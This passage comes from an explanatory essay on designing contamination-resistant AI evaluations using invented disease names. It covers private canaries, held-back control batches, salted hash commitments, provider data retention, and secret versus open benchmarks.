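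A private canary is an invented item that the team keeps unpublished alongside its controls, so using it doesn't depend on anyone outside the team. If the canary's marker turns up in an answer, the store has probably leaked. A held-back control is used for comparison. The team makes it by the same procedure as the published items and chooses at random which items stay offline. A control's marker could also reveal a leak, but the team wants to ask about each control in only one round. It can ask about a canary as often as it likes because the canary's acceptance rate isn't part of the result.

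### A design with 120 names

Suppose the disease team starts again and plans three rounds of testing, perhaps a year apart. It divides 120 invented names as follows:

| Group | Names | Where the pages are | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 40 | Online | Exposed condition |
| Three control batches | 20 each | Three separate offline files | Control condition, one batch per round |
| Private canaries | 20 | Split between the same three files | Warning of a leak |

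The work then goes in this order:

1. The team invents the names and writes a page about each, all from the same instructions. Every page gets a marker, which is an occupation and a town that a computer draws at random from two lists of a thousand. Torvenosis might come out as a disease of piano tuners in Ostrava.
2. It searches the web for each name and replaces any that someone already uses.
3. It publishes a salted hash of each name with its marker and page. This fixes the list without revealing it.
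4. It assigns the names to the groups at random.
5. It puts 40 pages online and stores the others. Each of the three files holds one control batch and six or seven canaries.
6. Some months later, it asks a chatbot about the canaries, the published names and the first control batch, on the same day and in the same words. No question contains a marker.
7. If a canary's marker appears in an answer, the team discards the whole batch filed with that canary and uses the next one.
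8. After the round, it releases the batch it used, together with the salts, and keeps the remaining batches for later rounds.

The team can check for the marker without revealing it by asking, "Who gets torvenosis, and where did it first appear?" Asking whether piano tuners in Ostrava get torvenosis would give the company running the chatbot the name and the marker together. If a later answer contained the marker, it might have come from the team's own question, so the canary would be useless.

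The marker combines an occupation with a town to make false alarms less likely. With 50 questions about each of 20 canaries, the team collects 1,000 answers. If the marker were only an occupation, and the chatbot guessed evenly among a thousand of them, about one answer would be expected to match by chance. Requiring the town as well cuts the chance of any false alarm to about 0.1%. The true risk is somewhat higher because real models produce some occupations and towns more often than others. A team could also calculate its markers from a secret, as Chen and colleagues did with their page codes, so that it has one fewer list that could leak.

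If even one canary has appeared, the team should discard the whole batch, because dropping only the leaked names could bias the control. Names were assigned to batches at random, so the next batch is a fair replacement. The decision must depend only on the canaries, because a team that discarded batches whenever the control rate looked too high would be selecting for the result it wanted.

Single-use batches also make the comparison less precise. If the acceptance rates of individual diseases have a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing the 40 published names with 20 controls gives a margin of error of about 11 points. Using all 60 controls at once would reduce it to 8.

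The design protects the controls better than the exposed condition. Once a paper names the 40 published diseases, news coverage can change the answers about them before the second round. To prevent this, the team would have to report only totals for those names until the last round, or publish new pages for each round. A medical journal has already cited bixonimania, an invented disease, as real, so a team would do better to invent 120 garden tools instead of diseases.

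### Hashing the list

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same fingerprint. By publishing the fingerprints, the team commits itself to the list before it has any results.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) sets out the two properties such a commitment needs. It must be hiding, meaning the published value reveals nothing about the text, and binding, meaning the team can't later claim the value stood for a different text. A plain hash is binding enough, but it doesn't hide a short name.

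Dalvenosis and torvenosis each consist of three letters followed by "venosis", and there are only 17,576 combinations of three letters. If the team hashed the bare names, anyone who knew the pattern could hash every combination and find the matches in under a second. Someone who didn't know the pattern could still find them by hashing every string of ten letters. There are about 141 trillion, which a machine that tried ten billion a second would get through in four hours.

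A salt is a long random string that the team adds to the text before hashing it and keeps secret until release. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) use a 32-byte salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. An outsider who correctly guesses "torvenosis" can no longer confirm the guess without the salt. A salt matters more when the hashed text has fewer possible values. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) propose that AI judges commit to a score before they learn which model wrote the answer. A score has so few possible values that anyone could immediately recover it from an unsalted hash.

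Each name needs its own hash and its own salt because the team releases the list in parts. A single hash of all 120 pages would be hard to guess, but nobody could check the first batch against it without seeing the other two batches. If the team used one salt for every name, releasing it with the first batch would make the remaining names guessable again.

The hashes show that the team didn't alter its list, but not that it assigned the names at random, since it could have redrawn the groups until the controls looked easy to dismiss. Karamuk and colleagues designed the NoCherry protocol for a similar problem with private benchmarks, where outsiders can't tell whether the sample of items an owner discloses is a fair one. The owner first registers its hashes with several independent servers. A random number generated after registration then determines which items the owner must reveal. The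 number comes from a public service that issues a new one every three seconds. The disease team could use such a number to assign its names to groups. Outsiders would then know which hashes belonged to controls without knowing the names behind them.

The team could still register several lists and show only the one with the most convenient draw. Karamuk and colleagues consider a dishonest benchmark owner with 10 bad items among 1,000, when the draw reveals 100 items. They calculate that the owner escapes detection 35% of the time with one attempt and 88% of the time with five secret attempts. NoCherry therefore allows only one list under a name agreed in advance, which works if at least one of the required servers is honest. Its designers have so far tested it only on a local set-up.

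### When no canary appears

Finding no canary markers in the answers shows that the controls are clean only if a leak of the controls would also have exposed canaries, a leaked canary's marker would have appeared in the answers, and the canaries don't all fail together.

Canaries can leak in some of the same ways as controls, but not all. If someone uploads a file of controls by mistake, the canaries in it go online too. But a team member who mentions torvenosis in a talk, or a forum post that calls it a hoax, exposes that control and no canary. The team can narrow the gap by keeping canaries and controls in the same folders, giving the same staff access to both, using both with the same chatbots, and including canary names wherever control names appear in a draft.

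Models differ greatly in how often they reveal a leaked canary, as Noor and colleagues found when they varied the number of copies. One of their four models, VaultGemma, whose original training limited how much it could memorise from any one text, never reproduced half of the planted details, even at 50 copies. The form of the canary matters too. *Train Once, Answer All* found that, among canaries that appeared only once in training, a "Gaussian watermark" revealed leakage better than a type built on a rare word. In the fine-tuning experiments of Schwarzschild and colleagues, models barely memorised a code that was also visible in the input, presumably because they could copy it. These results come from small models, and none gives a detection rate for a commercial chatbot.

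The design can supply a rough estimate of how often a leaked page would be detected, because the 40 published pages also have markers. If the chatbot produces the right marker for 12 of them, the detection rate for pages known to be online is 30%. If it produces none, the absence of private canaries from its answers is very weak evidence that nothing leaked. The estimate best fits leaks onto the open web. The rate could be higher or lower for a file that entered the training data by another route.

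If each leaked canary has a 30% chance of showing, the chance that ten leaked canaries all fail to show is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. This figure applies only if all ten leaked and their chances of showing were independent. The next table gives the figure for other cases. Its last column assumes that the team put the chance of such a leak at 10% before it checked.

| What leaked | Chance that no marker appears | Chance of the leak after no marker appears |
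|---|---|---|
| Ten canaries, each with a separate chance of showing | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| The seven canaries filed with one batch, each with a separate chance | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| Each page with a one-in-five chance, ten canaries checked | 54% | 5.6% |
| Ten canaries in one shared file, which all show or all fail | 70% | 7.2% |
| Controls only | 100% | 10% |

Storing canaries in the same file as the controls makes them likely to leak together, which is what the team wants. But if a chatbot's search service misses the leaked file, it misses every canary inside. Ten canaries in one file therefore detect a leak about as well as one, and adding ten more to that file wouldn't help. Keeping the batches in separate files helps a little, because a leak of one file is weaker evidence that the others have leaked.

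So if no canaries appear, the estimated chance of a leak falls by a factor of between one and thirty in these examples. The team should report the number of canaries, how it stored them, how many questions it asked and how often the published markers appeared, so that readers can judge which case applies.

### Services that see every question

A company that runs a chatbot receives every question, including those about names that are supposed to be secret. In the first round, it would see 80 unknown diseases in a single day. If it keeps the questions and trains on them, the names will be in later models' training data.

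First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published, shows how hard it is to keep test questions private. Before the first set appeared in February 2026, the team tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team switched off the use of its data for training, but Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. By the team's reading of the terms, OpenAI can keep a chat for longer once it is no longer linked to its author, and Google can keep a chat for up to three years if human reviewers have looked at it.

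For the second set of problems, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) ran preliminary tests only on services that promised to retain no data. This ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which wasn't available on those terms. They included it in the final test, when they were about to publish the problems anyway.

Outsiders can't verify that a company follows its retention terms. Running an open model on the team's own computers avoids this problem if search is off, and suits a first trial of the 120 names, but it can't show how ChatGPT or Gemini would answer. For hosted chatbots, the best protection is to use each control only once. The company may learn the name torvenosis from the first round, but this won't matter in the second because the team will use different names.

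Canaries are asked about repeatedly, so a company may come to know their names well. This matters less because the questions never contain the canaries' markers. A later model might treat a canary as real because it has seen the name so often, but it could produce markers such as the piano tuners or Ostrava only by luck.

### Checking items that nobody can see

Readers can't judge the quality of a secret control. A team might have made its unpublished names sillier than its published ones, by accident or to get a larger effect. When the team releases the first batch, readers can compare those names with the published pages the team has identified, and check both against the hashes. Because the batches were drawn at random, the first is also a fair sample of the other two.

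The team could go further and reveal a few unused items chosen by a public random number. This would probably catch widespread faults but miss rare ones. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that revealing 10 of 100 items has a 67% chance of including at least one faulty item if 10 are faulty, and a 10% chance if only one is. Each item revealed also leaves one fewer to use.

Neither method shows that the team kept its items secret. An outside custodian can help by holding the items and running the tests, as the First Proof Foundation did for the second set of problems. It ran four AI systems on its own cloud account between 28 May and 1 June 2026, labelled their solutions with animal names so that the referees wouldn't know which system wrote each one, and committed to releasing the problems, solutions and logs on 10 June. The problem contributors also agreed not to work for AI companies from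 March to September.

Custodians need money, however, and much of it comes from the companies whose systems are being tested. First Proof disclosed unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of the four systems tested was OpenAI's. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. According to Abouzaid and colleagues' February paper, OpenAI has access to some of the problems and solutions, while the research organisation Epoch AI holds the full set. Such a benchmark may be hidden from most developers but not all. A team that keeps controls with a custodian should therefore say who has seen which items.

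Few evaluations report this kind of detail. In *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato had two outside coders examine 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Only 5% fully described their controls against test items entering the training data, and 21% mentioned the subject. The coders agreed on only about 69% of the documents for this question, so the figures are rough. Angulo and colleagues propose that every published score come with a short form that allows "unknown" as an answer. For the disease team, the form would record for each round whether search was on, what the company promised to delete and what the canaries showed.

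### A secret item with a familiar form

A model can be familiar with a type of test item even when the item itself is secret. Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five kinds by the precaution each gets past, and argue that a private test set stops only the first, in which the items themselves enter the training data. In the other four, the model has read the sources behind an item, learned how a predicted event turned out, become familiar with the pattern of the questions, or found the answer during the test. Invented diseases rule out two of these, because they have no sources or outcomes to learn about. A model can still recognize the pattern of the questions or find the answer on a page that becomes reachable by search.

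One problem in the second First Proof set was unpublished but closely resembled one its author had already solved in print. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting the published proof. Several solutions reused the earlier paper's terminology and labels without citing it. Although the problem itself hadn't leaked, it was much less novel to the systems than its unpublished status suggested.

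When the disease team describes its method in a paper, models can learn to recognize the pattern. The team can reduce the damage by using several kinds of names from the start, with different endings and page layouts. For example, the 120 names might include 30 diseases, 30 garden tools, 30 villages and 30 board games, and the team would make the random draw separately within each kind. If models later accept fewer of the diseases in both conditions but no fewer of the villages, they have probably learned to doubt invented diseases.

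The team can also withhold the name endings, page instructions and exact questions until the third batch is finished, and use its first paper to explain the design and give the totals. It can hash the withheld documents now so that readers can later confirm that nothing changed. But releasing the first batch reveals its forms. If later batches reuse those forms, newer models may treat them all as doubtful, while switching to new forms means the rounds are no longer strictly comparable.

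### The case for full openness

Publishing everything immediately has advantages. Other researchers can find a badly matched name or a scoring mistake before anyone relies on the result. They can also rerun the test on models the original team didn't test. No company gets privileged access, and nobody has to trust a custodian. In February, Abouzaid and colleagues published their questions immediately so that everyone could examine them, accepting that they couldn't reuse them. They held back only the answers, in encrypted form, for about a week.

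Open benchmarks can also be updated with new material. RealMath, another benchmark they describe, publishes questions drawn from mathematics papers that appeared after the tested models' training data ended, and replaces those questions from time to time. Angulo and colleagues likewise recommend publishing the procedure that generates a test, so anyone can make a new version.

This argument is stronger for invented names than for mathematics. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce a few suitable questions a year, whereas a small team could write 120 pages about garden tools in a week or two. The team could publish all the pages after one round and write new ones for the next. That is the better plan for a single comparison, because the controls no longer need to be kept private once the answers have been collected.

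Using new names in each round of a repeated comparison brings back the problem of mismatched sets, because names from 2028 may be more or less believable than those from 2026. Three batches drawn from one pool differ in this way only by chance. This is the main benefit of holding controls back, and it justifies keeping them secret only until the last round. The team should announce the release date at the start so that it can't delay disclosure when a result is embarrassing. Abouzaid and colleagues said they would release their answers on 13 February and posted them that day.
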